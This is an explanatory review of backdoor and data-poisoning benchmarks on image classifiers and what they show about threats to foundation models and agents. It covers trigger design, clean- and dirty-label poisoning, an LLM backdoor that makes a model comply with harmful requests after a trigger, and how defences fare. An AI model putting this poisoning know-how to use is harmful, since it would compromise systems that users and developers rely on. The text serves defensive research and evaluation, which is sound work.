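# What small-scale backdoor benchmarks can show about threats to foundation models

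## What a backdoor benchmark measures and what a threat assessment needs

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the example of a network that reads road signs for a self-driving car. The network recognises stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them, in which case it reports a speed limit. Testing it on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the sticker isn't in them.

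Researchers study backdoor attacks mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data, models, attacks and defences that let different groups compare results. The models are usually small image classifiers, but laboratories and governments now worry about foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) and the software agents built on them. How much of the benchmark evidence also holds for these larger systems depends on what the benchmarks measured and on what someone assessing a real threat would need to know.

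### How a backdoor gets into a model

To build the road-sign backdoor, the attacker takes some photographs of stop signs, adds the sticker to each, labels them "speed limit" and mixes them into the training set. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its predictions fit the examples. Ordinary stop signs are still labeled correctly, and only the sticker distinguishes the mislabeled ones, so the network learns to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues give the attacker two aims. The model must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own validation data, which the attacker never sees, or the user will reject it. On inputs with the trigger, its output must differ from that of an honestly trained model.

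A language model has no short list of labels to choose from, but it can be backdoored in much the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model learns by predicting the next one. If the attack works, the trained model continues ordinary text normally but produces gibberish after the trigger. Gibberish is easy to measure and mostly a nuisance. The researchers also set up a more harmful backdoor, in which the model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger follows them.

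In both cases the attacker has to act twice, once before or during training and once when the model is in use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) similarly divides backdoor attacks into an injection phase and an activation phase.

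### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

The notation is simple. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate defences, write the training set as N pairs (x, y), each an input with its correct label. The attacker picks M of them, with M much smaller than N, and passes each one through a trigger function φ, which takes a clean input x and a trigger t and returns a poisoned input:

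x̂ = φ(x, t)

For the road sign, φ pastes a sticker into the photograph; for text, it might append a phrase. Some trigger functions use the same pattern for every input, and others compute a new one for each. The poison count is M, and the poisoning rate is M/N.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 small pictures in ten classes. An attacker pastes a white square into the corner of ten of them and relabels those ten "bird". The poison count is 10 and the poisoning rate is 10/1,000, or 1%.

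The test set has 100 new pictures, ten from each class. Without the square, the model labels 92 correctly, so its clean accuracy (CA) is 92%. The tester pastes the square onto the 90 pictures that do not show birds, and the model labels 81 of them as birds. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, is 81/90, or 90%.

The tester leaves out the ten bird pictures because "bird" is the right answer for them. Leaving them out hardly matters in a ten-class test. In a two-class test, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, half the inputs may already belong to the target class. If they were counted, an attack that failed completely could score about 50%. It also helps to train a second model without the poison for comparison. If that model has a CA of 93% and classifies two of the 90 pictures as birds, the backdoor has lowered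 accuracy by one point and accounts for nearly all of the 81 errors.

For generated text, researchers have to decide what counts as a success. One backdoor that Souly and colleagues study makes a model switch from English to German. They define ASR as the share of outputs with the trigger that switch to German, and CA as the share of outputs without the trigger that don't. A model could therefore score 100% on CA while answering every question wrongly, so CA here measures something different from the 92% CA in the picture example. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they used another language model to classify each answer as compliance or refusal, so the score also depends on the classifying model.

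### Labels, data and weights

Relabelling stop signs as speed limits is a dirty-label attack, which a person could spot by looking through the training set for pictures that don't match their labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the other large family, clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct. For example, an attacker who wants the white square to trigger the label "bird" may put it only on pictures of birds.

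This is a problem for the attacker because a network can learn to recognise birds by their shape and ignore the square. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) proposes altering the bird pictures slightly, so that they are harder for a network to classify but still look like birds to a person. The square then becomes the easier cue. Clean-label attacks matter where an outsider can supply examples but somebody else labels them. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and anti-virus software labels it.

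The distinction is less clear for text scraped from the web. The training target is the next token, so no separate labeller is involved, and whoever writes the page writes both the trigger and the words that follow it.

An attacker may also alter the model directly instead of poisoning its data. In NIST's terms, data poisoning means inserting or changing training examples, while model poisoning means controlling the model's parameters. The attacker in *BadNets* is a malicious supplier of trained networks, who can poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set the weights by hand. A low poisoning rate matters little to this supplier, who controls the whole training set, but it matters a great deal to an outsider trying to slip a few examples past a developer. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threat model, which states what the attacker and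 defender are assumed to know, control and want.

### From CIFAR-10 to a foundation model

CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset in this literature. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. ResNet-18, a network often used with it, has about 11 million parameters.

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the ResNet, and its training data comes to about 5,000 tokens for every pixel in the CIFAR-10 training set, though this comparison is only rough because pixels and tokens are different kinds of data. Even 13 billion parameters is small compared with the largest models in commercial use.

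Language models differ from benchmark classifiers in size, but perhaps more importantly in how they are trained. A CIFAR-10 classifier is trained once and then tested. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, describe a longer process for language models. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning on example requests and answers follows, and then preference learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. These later stages are part of post-training, which makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Customers may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own.

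Finally, someone may build the model into an agent, a program that lets it browse the web, run commands or send messages. This gives attackers more ways to plant a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers three for agents alone. The developer may fine-tune on recorded task runs that an attacker supplied, start from a base model that already has a backdoor, or collect training runs from an environment, such as a web page, that an attacker has tampered with. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the word "poisoning" is too vague by itself because it may refer to pretraining data, alignment data, a tool description or an agent's memory.

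### The links between access and harm

A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely an attack is to cause harm in a given deployment and how severe that harm would be. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) similarly defines risk as typically a function of adverse impact and likelihood of occurrence (as reproduced in the InterPARES Trust glossary). An overview of the guide published by ICANN divides likelihood into the chance that somebody with the capability and intent starts the attack and the chance that the attack, once begun, does damage.

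For backdoors, the path from start to damage has six links, and an attack has to pass all of them.

| Link | In the field | In a typical benchmark run |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data or weights | The attacker gets examples into the training set, or gets hold of the model | The researcher already has both |
| Implanting | Training, or an edit to the weights, produces the backdoor | ASR and CA together show whether it did |
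| Survival through later training | The backdoor outlasts every later stage | There is usually no later stage, apart from a defence under test |
| Escape from detection | Filters, tests and inspections all miss it | The researcher assumes this, or runs a listed defence against a fixed attack |
| Activation | The trigger reaches the deployed model, and the model responds | The researcher adds the trigger to each test input, and ASR counts the responses |
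| Harmful action | The response does damage that nobody prevents | The wrong output goes into a results file |

The typical benchmark measures implanting and activation, and its designers take the rest as given. It covers only part of activation, because attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the model misbehaves when the trigger is already in the input. It doesn't measure whether someone can put the trigger there, for example by placing a sticker on a stop sign or getting a phrase into an email that an agent will read.

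The point about detection also needs qualifying, because many benchmarks include defences. BackdoorBench, a widely used suite for image classifiers, pairs its attacks with defences for fair comparison. But the attacks are fixed, meaning that their designers chose them before knowing the defence and do not adapt them to it.

He and colleagues' strongest objection concerns access. They object that studies of language models often assume, without justification, that the attacker can tamper with training data, although developers filter web data and produce much of their post-training data under their own supervision. They also argue that an attacker who controls one stage seldom knows what the later ones will be, so the effect of the poison may fade before release. Both points are reasons to demand evidence that an attacker could gain access and that the poison's effect would last until release,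 but neither point shows whether these conditions hold.

Whether a triggered backdoor causes harm depends less on the model than on the system around it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for an agent to leak a secret: it has access to the secret, the trigger is active, it has authority to act, a channel to the outside is open, and someone can receive the result. A backdoored chat model running locally, with no tools or network access, can mislead its user when triggered but can't delete anything. The same model in an agent with cloud credentials could delete any data those credentials allow it to.

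Matsuoka adds that, throughout this field, showing each link is feasible in separate experiments does not show that anyone has passed along the whole chain, or that the chance of passing each link stays the same once they are joined. Improving the odds at one link can reduce them at another. For example, an attacker who adds more poisoned examples to implant a backdoor more reliably also leaves more for a filter to find. So one cannot simply multiply the ASR from one paper by the detection rate from another.

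### Four claims that people draw from a benchmark

A benchmark that covers two links can still be useful, depending on the claim it is used to support. People tend to conflate four different claims.

The weakest claim is that an attack is possible. One success proves it for the setting where it occurred. To extend the claim to a foundation model, a researcher needs a reason to think the same mechanism is at work there and, eventually, a demonstration on a model of that kind. One successful demonstration is enough, whatever the small experiments showed. A failed attempt to plant a backdoor in a small classifier is less informative, because another design might work, and so might the same design in a larger model.

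A benchmark run at one dataset size doesn't show how much poisoned data an attacker would need at another. For example, a benchmark that poisons 1% of 50,000 images uses 500 poisoned images. An attacker facing a dataset a thousand times larger might need the same number or the same percentage, which would be 500,000 images. Only experiments at several dataset sizes can show which. Even then, the result applies only to the behaviour, trigger and threat model tested, and changing any of them requires a new measurement.

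Benchmarks are for ranking methods. If one defence cuts ASR to 5% and another only to 12% under identical conditions, the comparison is fair and the first did better. To show that this ranking holds in other settings, researchers need to run the same methods across many datasets, architectures and attacks. The ranking can hold even if the scores change. If the two defences left ASR at 40% and 60% on a large model, the first would still rank higher, but neither would offer much protection.

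The claim that a defence is sufficient is much stronger, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Stopping many fixed attacks gives the claim some support, but a single successful attack refutes it. The relevant test is therefore an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. NIST notes that mitigations in this area are mostly empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, without a proof that they do.

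Whether a defence is good enough also depends on how often the attacker can try. Suppose a defence reduces ASR to 2%, a strong benchmark result. An attacker who can present the trigger a hundred times, with an independent 2% chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower. But judging whether 2% is good enough requires the number of attempts and the damage from a single success, which the benchmark score doesn't include.

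## Standard benchmarks on small image classifiers

Most numbers in the backdoor literature come from one short experiment, which researchers repeat with different attacks, defences, datasets, networks or poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides common code for the whole procedure, and other groups were still downloading its models in 2026.

### One run from start to finish

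The simplest attack in the suite is the fixed patch from *BadNets*, and the simplest defence is to train the network a little more on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack code pastes a white square, 3 pixels by 3, into the bottom right corner of 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and relabels them all as airplanes. The researchers train a network on the mixture for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and then apply the defence using a clean sample equal to 5% of the training set. The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022) lists such settings for every method.

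Besides CA and ASR, Wu and colleagues measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that still get their true label. After a defence, the network may label a patched ship "truck" instead of "airplane", the attacker's target. This change lowers ASR but doesn't raise robust accuracy, because the label is still wrong.

For this attack on PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18, the project's published results include these rows:

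| Defence | CA | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.32% | 95.03% | 4.67% |
| Fine-tuning | 89.96% | 1.48% | 89.39% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.31% | 57.13% | 41.62% |

Fine-tuning does very well here. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and restores the true label of most patched pictures. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the rest. Despite the extra step, the model still labels more than half of the patched pictures as airplanes.

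To rank defences by a single number, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, the longer paper that followed, use the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in CA) + 1] / 2

Fine-tuning scores (0.9355 − 0.0136 + 1)/2, or 0.96, and fine-pruning scores 0.69. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so 0.69 is a smaller improvement than it seems. The formula also gives equal weight to a point of lost accuracy and a point of remaining attack success, which may be less suitable for a particular deployment than for a leaderboard.

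### How fragile the early results were

Before common benchmark suites existed, each new attack was usually tested with its own network, dataset and training recipe. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested how much these differences affected results. They rebuilt four published attacks as faithfully as they could, ran 100 randomised trials of each, and then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

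Two of the four attacks are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor is an early form of the label-consistent attack, which slightly alters correctly labelled pictures. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the training pictures contain no visible patch. The attacker adjusts them until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of patched pictures, and shows the patch only at test time. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, depend on the same kind of data poisoning but need no trigger, because they aim to get one chosen picture misclassified.

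| Set-up | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 86% | 69% | 92% | 88% |
| Ordinary training recipe | 1% | 11% | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% | 4% | 88% (no change made) |
| Smaller changes to the pictures | 10% | 59% | 7% | 80% |
| Separate data for pretraining and fine-tuning | 2% | 25% | 16% | 100% |
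| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 86% (no change made) | 2% | 4% | 16% |

The figures are success rates, mostly with a standard error of three to five points. (For convex polytope under the ordinary recipe, the paper's main text gives 19% and its appendix 12%.)

The most striking row is the "ordinary training recipe", which means normalising the data, training with stochastic gradient descent, and randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures. These steps were all routine by then and nobody designed them as a defence, yet together they cut the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. In a possibly related result, Wu and colleagues later found that networks learned the small *BadNets* patch slowly, perhaps because cropping and flipping disturb it, although they did learn it eventually.

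Dataset size also affected attack success. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% and enlarged the training set. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in about 4% of trials with 100 poisoned pictures among 10,000, and in 92% with 500 among 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell, from 100% with five poisoned pictures among 500 to 26% with the full training set. Results from two papers that report the same poisoning rate may therefore not be comparable if their training sets differ in size.

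They remedied this with a fixed test that gives every attack the same randomly drawn pictures and limits changes to each pixel to at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The test runs each attack against both networks the attacker knows and networks the attacker has never seen. All backdoor attacks use a 5-by-5-pixel patch. When the researchers trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, the two backdoors succeeded 1% and 2.7% of the time.

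Those low scores are better evidence about how far to trust a headline ASR than about how safe any model is. The test limits pixel changes so that a person looking at the pictures would notice nothing, but an attacker can ignore that limit if nobody inspects the pictures. The crude *BadNets* patch, with its wrong labels, reached 95% in the run above. Newer methods also did better within the fixed test. A trigger-free attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every trial on one dataset when the attacker knew the network, but in only about 10% when the attacker didn't. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the published methods posed no practical threat, while some recent ones deserved concern.

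### How BackdoorBench grew

The 2022 version of BackdoorBench had 8 attacks and 9 defences. Wu and colleagues ran each attack against each defence, and also with no defence, for every combination of five networks, four datasets and five poisoning rates. That gives 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5, or 8,000 runs, including 800 without a defence.

By 2024 the code covered 20 attacks and 32 defences, with reported results for 11,492 attack-defence pairs. The datasets were still CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (as many pictures as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes), GTSRB (39,209 training pictures of German traffic signs) and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training pictures in 200 classes). The poisoning rates were still 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. But the networks had changed to PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language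 model processes tokens.

The headline numbers need some care. Running 20 attacks against 32 defences in all 80 combinations of network, dataset and poisoning rate would take 51,200 runs, so 11,492 is less than a quarter of the full grid. The paper describes 12 attacks against 16 defences in each setting, which would still come to 15,360. Part of the shortfall may be that some defences work on batch-normalisation layers, which not every network has. Either way, "20 attacks and 32 defences" describes the code library, and a method can be in the library without having faced most of the others. (The most similar benchmark, TrojanZoo, had 8 attacks and 14 defences by Wu and colleagues' count, and its authors looked more closely at matters such as trigger size and transparency.)

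Two choices affect how the rankings should be read. Wu and colleagues left out methods that were hard to reproduce, so the suite favours simpler ones. They also fixed each method's settings, using its developers' recommendations where there were any, instead of tuning them for each dataset and opposing attack or defence. They argue that nobody in practice would know how to tune them, so reporting the best score from a long search would be misleading. This seems right for defenders, who don't know which attack they will face. It is less convincing for attackers, who can test settings on their own network before poisoning anything.

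### What the runs found

Wu and colleagues conclude overall that most defences weaken backdoors without much loss of clean accuracy. Their plots support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about backdoors. At a 5% poisoning rate on PreAct-ResNet18, clean accuracy stays close to its undefended level in most attack-defence pairs. But the 2022 paper reports that, on CIFAR-10 at the same rate, most defences fail to remove the backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The exception is adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances of their weights.

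Most defences deal easily with *BadNets*. They do much worse on all four datasets against Blended, an attack from the same year that mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. Success against *BadNets* alone is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works in general.

Most defences also score clearly lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three other datasets, and Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test on larger data. Size may not fully explain the drop, because Tiny ImageNet also has more classes and the networks learn it less well. PreAct-ResNet18 reaches only 58% accuracy there without any attack. Still, the drop between small datasets is a reason not to assume that defence scores hold on a very large one.

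The least expected finding is that, under several defences, ASR rises with the poisoning rate at first and then drops sharply, so an attacker who poisons 10% of the data can do worse than one who poisons 5%. With no defence, ASR generally rises with the poisoning rate.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is a defence that relies on networks usually learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the 1% of training pictures that the network seems to learn fastest (500 in CIFAR-10) and later trains the network to unlearn them. Against the label-consistent attack at a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so ABL trained the network to unlearn 500 clean pictures and did not remove the backdoor.

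Fine-tuning shows the same pattern for a different reason. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network already classifies 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. At 10%, it classifies 92% correctly, which leaves more errors to correct, and correcting them seems to disrupt the backdoor too. Wu and colleagues repeated these runs with five random seeds and found the same trends, although ABL's results varied widely at low poisoning rates.

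A high poisoning rate is a doubtful default for testing defences, because some defences look best against an attacker who poisons more data than necessary. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a defence paper from August 2026, still reports its main results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB at a 10% poisoning rate.

Some of the other findings are harder to interpret. Four of the eight attacks in the 2022 suite, including *BadNets*, failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. This may be because the network learned poorly in general, rather than because its architecture resists poisoning. When trained the same way on clean CIFAR-10, it classified only 65% of the test images correctly, compared with 94% for PreAct-ResNet18.

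Moving the trigger also gave uneven results. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the patch in one top corner often responded when it appeared in the other top corner, but not when it appeared at the bottom. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. These results are little help in judging how a real sticker would work from a new angle.

### Vision transformers in 2026

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, March 2026) uses ready-made backdoored ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench. The paper reports, citing the BackdoorBench leaderboard, that defences which work well on older convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers.

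Not all the attacks carry over either. At a 1% poisoning rate, some of the downloaded models reached an ASR of only about 40–70%, and attacks at lower rates generally failed. The researchers dropped the low-frequency attack because its ASR on the available transformers was always under 5%. A backdoor with a 40% ASR could still do a lot of damage in some settings. But a model listed as backdoored may be only partly so, and a defence tested on it would then get credit for stopping an attack that often failed without it.

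What Karayalçin and colleagues wanted from these models was an account of how the backdoor works inside the network. They passed pairs of pictures through it, one clean and one with the trigger, and recorded the activations, which are the internal numbers that the network computes for each input. At each layer they averaged the difference:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

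The result is a direction in the network's internal space. If the backdoor depends on this direction, removing it from the weights should remove the backdoor. For a weight matrix W and a direction r̂, the new matrix is W − r̂r̂ᵀW, whose output has no component along r̂.

They did this to 33 models whose original ASR was at least 90%. Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. The results are good evidence that a single direction controls most of these backdoors, but they point out that the method isn't a usable defence, because computing r requires already knowing the trigger.

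### The case for small benchmarks

That kind of work is a large part of the case for continuing to use small models. Wu and colleagues planted the backdoors in these models, so researchers know what they should find. They can compare dozens of models that differ in one respect, remove a component, and see what changes. The findings may suggest what to look for in a larger model, even if the scores don't carry over. Methods can also transfer from language models to small classifiers. Karayalçin and colleagues took theirs from a study showing that a single direction controls refusal in language models.

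The more obvious argument for using small classifiers is cost. Wu and colleagues ran their tests on servers with RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards that a university group can afford. Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter language model 8,000 times to compare defences would be far too expensive. Even with small networks, cost can limit the number of trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues cut one of their Tiny ImageNet tests from 100 trials to 25 so that groups with modest resources could repeat it.

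Small image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat experiments many times, but the early papers did this too little. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one original study had tested its attack on CIFAR-10 with just ten trials, and that others used a single pair of classes. BackdoorBench fixes its random seeds and offers the poisoned data and trained models for download, so a sceptic can check a disputed number without guessing how somebody else trained a network.

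Exhaustive comparison can also reveal unexpected results. Against the label-consistent attack, ABL isolated only poisoned samples at a 10% poisoning rate but appeared useless at 5%, so testing at either rate alone would have been misleading. Small benchmarks are probably the best tool available for ranking methods under stated conditions and for catching claims that fail when the training recipe changes.

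### What they leave out

Scale is the most visible gap. ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters, is roughly 1/150 the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The small benchmarks have no series of similar models in different sizes from which to extrapolate to models that large. Their networks differ in architecture as well as size, so a trend across them could reflect either.

The standard threat model also leaves out pretraining on broad data. In a typical benchmark run, the attacker poisons a tidy, labelled dataset for the same task the network will be tested on. An attacker who poisons web text doesn't know which tasks the finished model will perform, and the poisoned text is mixed with vast amounts of unrelated material.

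The output is also simpler. A classifier in BackdoorBench chooses among at most 200 labels, so an attack can be scored by checking whether a triggered image gets the target label. A backdoored language model can write insecure code or slant a summary, which is much harder to score. Wu and colleagues included language models in their plans in 2024, and separate suites such as BackdoorLLM have since covered them.

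In a standard run, the only training after the backdoor is planted is the defence itself, usually on clean images from the same dataset. There is no stage like instruction tuning or preference learning. The attacks are also fixed, so the scores don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

The attacker's level of access gets the least attention. Two of the eight attacks in the 2022 suite assume that the attacker controls the training process, yet they appear in the same charts as attacks that only poison the data. In a small check of how much data an attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the sources of the first 100 results. No single source supplied more than 14 images for any class, and most supplied far fewer. They calculated that in a dataset with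 1,000 classes, an attacker who poisoned a tenth of one class would control 0.01% of the data. That is a tenth of the lowest rate that BackdoorBench tests.

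## Reviews and repeat tests of defences on larger image datasets

The largest dataset in BackdoorBench has 100,000 training pictures, and most defences score worse on it than on the smaller ones. Abad and colleagues tested defences on a larger dataset, ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their November 2025 review counts what 183 papers on backdoor defences tested. It also reports about 3,000 new runs, in which they tried 16 of those defences on three datasets of increasing difficulty.

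### What 183 papers tested

The papers date from 2018 to 2025 and come almost entirely from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. Abad and colleagues added two older defences from elsewhere, fine-pruning and STRIP, because later papers often use them for comparison. Of the other 181 papers, 135 appeared in 2023 or later, so the figures mostly describe recent practice.

Defences are usually tested on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues report that 73% were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even easier dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. A typical paper covers three datasets, one to three kinds of network (most often a version of ResNet) and one to five attacks.

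Those attacks are old. The two most common, *BadNets* and Blended, both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues name SIG as the newest of the five most used and date it to 2021, but the paper they cite for it is about something else. SIG comes from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), which describes adding a faint wave pattern to some training images without changing their labels. The defences that researchers use for comparison are also old. The newest of the five most popular is anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from 2021.

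Only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of stealth, meaning how hard the attack is to notice. An attack can be stealthy in one respect and obvious in another. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, is hard to see but leaves clear traces in the network's internal representation of the picture, while Adap-Blend is easy to see but leaves little trace there. A defence that looks for these traces may do well against WaNet and miss Adap-Blend, and readers have little warning of this when a paper doesn't measure stealth.

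About 5% of papers report how long the defence takes to run, and most don't discuss its effect on a model without a backdoor. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report clean accuracy (CA), although most report attack success rate (ASR). Some of the gap may come from inconsistent names for the same measurement, a problem Abad and colleagues also found. Where the gap is real, it matters because a defence can bring ASR to zero by ruining the model.

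### Two claims that don't match the counts

By Abad and colleagues' count, 58% of the 181 papers in their table consider an adaptive attacker: about 55% of the 133 from AI conferences and 67% of the 48 from security conferences. These percentages are consistent, since the two groups together come to about 105 papers, or 58% of the total. The statement in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test against adaptive attackers is therefore wrong, at least if considering one in some form is enough. The count gives weak and determined attempts equal weight.

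The other problem is that the 73% figure has two definitions. In one place it is the share of defences "evaluated on" MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in the conclusion it is the share that "evaluate only on" them. A paper that used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K would be included in the 73% under the first definition but not the second.

The review's other figures favour the first wording. Abad and colleagues report that most defences were tested on three datasets, so if "most" means more than half, fewer than half of the papers can have used nothing beyond MNIST and CIFAR-10. The safe reading is that about three quarters of the papers used at least one of these two easy datasets and about a fifth used ImageNet-1K. The figures don't show how many papers used only easy datasets, especially since the third dataset is often another small one, such as the German traffic signs in BackdoorBench.

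### The attacks before any defence

Abad and colleagues' experiments used the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and the networks ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences on clean data. The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (which adds one calculated pattern of noise to every picture) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack from 2023).

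CIFAR-100 is the only dataset on which all five attacks work when no defence is in place. AdvDoor has an average ASR of about 99% there but never exceeds 6% on MNIST or 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus averages 69% on CIFAR-100 and stays below 2% on the other two datasets.

Narcissus is at a disadvantage on ImageNet-1K because it poisons only images that already belong to the target class. A whole class is 0.1% of the dataset, a fifth of the lowest poisoning rate in the study. This doesn't explain the failure of AdvDoor, a dirty-label attack without this limit. Attacks, like defences, can fail to carry over to larger datasets, and the ImageNet-1K results for defences rest on three attacks instead of five.

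### From MNIST to ImageNet-1K

On MNIST, several defences look good. The best is PDB, in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. It keeps clean accuracy (CA) at about 99% and the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. Neural attention distillation (NAD) is close behind. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal attention patterns.

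The table gives results for the two harder datasets at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100: CA | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: CA | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor | 62.2% | 22.0% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD | Imitates a cleaned copy | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to one part of the network and replaces that part | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
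| I-BAU | Trains the network to ignore small disturbances that change its answers | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | Removes training pictures with unusual internal representations | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| BadExpert | Builds a second model to flag triggered inputs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Metasift | Picks out a clean part of the training set | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

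For comparison, undefended networks average about 75% CA and 74% ASR on CIFAR-100 across all the poisoning rates. On ImageNet-1K, they average about 71% CA and 74% ASR with the three attacks that work there.

PDB and NAD still perform best on CIFAR-100, though they reduce accuracy by more than ten points. They lower ASR to 1% or less against simple triggers, but their average ASR is about 20%, mainly because of harder attacks such as Narcissus. Trap and Replace is a middling compromise against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and CA of about 53%.

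Neither of the two leading defences is usable on ImageNet-1K. PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit. NAD finished, but its CA is 0.1%, the score expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. For such a network, an ASR of 50% does not measure whether the backdoor still works. A network that gives the same answer for every image has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the attacker's target and 0% if it isn't, and a mixture of the two would average near 50%. The runs on clean data support this explanation, because NAD's ASR is also 50% there, with no backdoor planted.

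ABL fails more selectively. On ImageNet-1K, the network keeps an accuracy of 69.7% when the training data is clean, but accuracy falls to 0.2% when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Testing the defence only on clean data would not reveal this failure.

Metasift is the only defence that works at this scale. It keeps the average attack success rate at or below about 1% at every poisoning rate, with no visible loss of accuracy, on all four networks, including the vision transformer. But on CIFAR-100 it is among the worst defences, with clean accuracy around 12% even without an attack and an attack success rate of 68% at the highest poisoning rate.

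Larger datasets were harder for most of these 16 defences, but not all. A group that screened them on CIFAR-100 and took only the best to ImageNet-1K would have discarded the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K. That defence may have done worse on CIFAR-100 because the dataset has just 500 training images per class, so keeping only a small part of them may leave too little to learn from. ImageNet-1K has more than twice as many per class. Abad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

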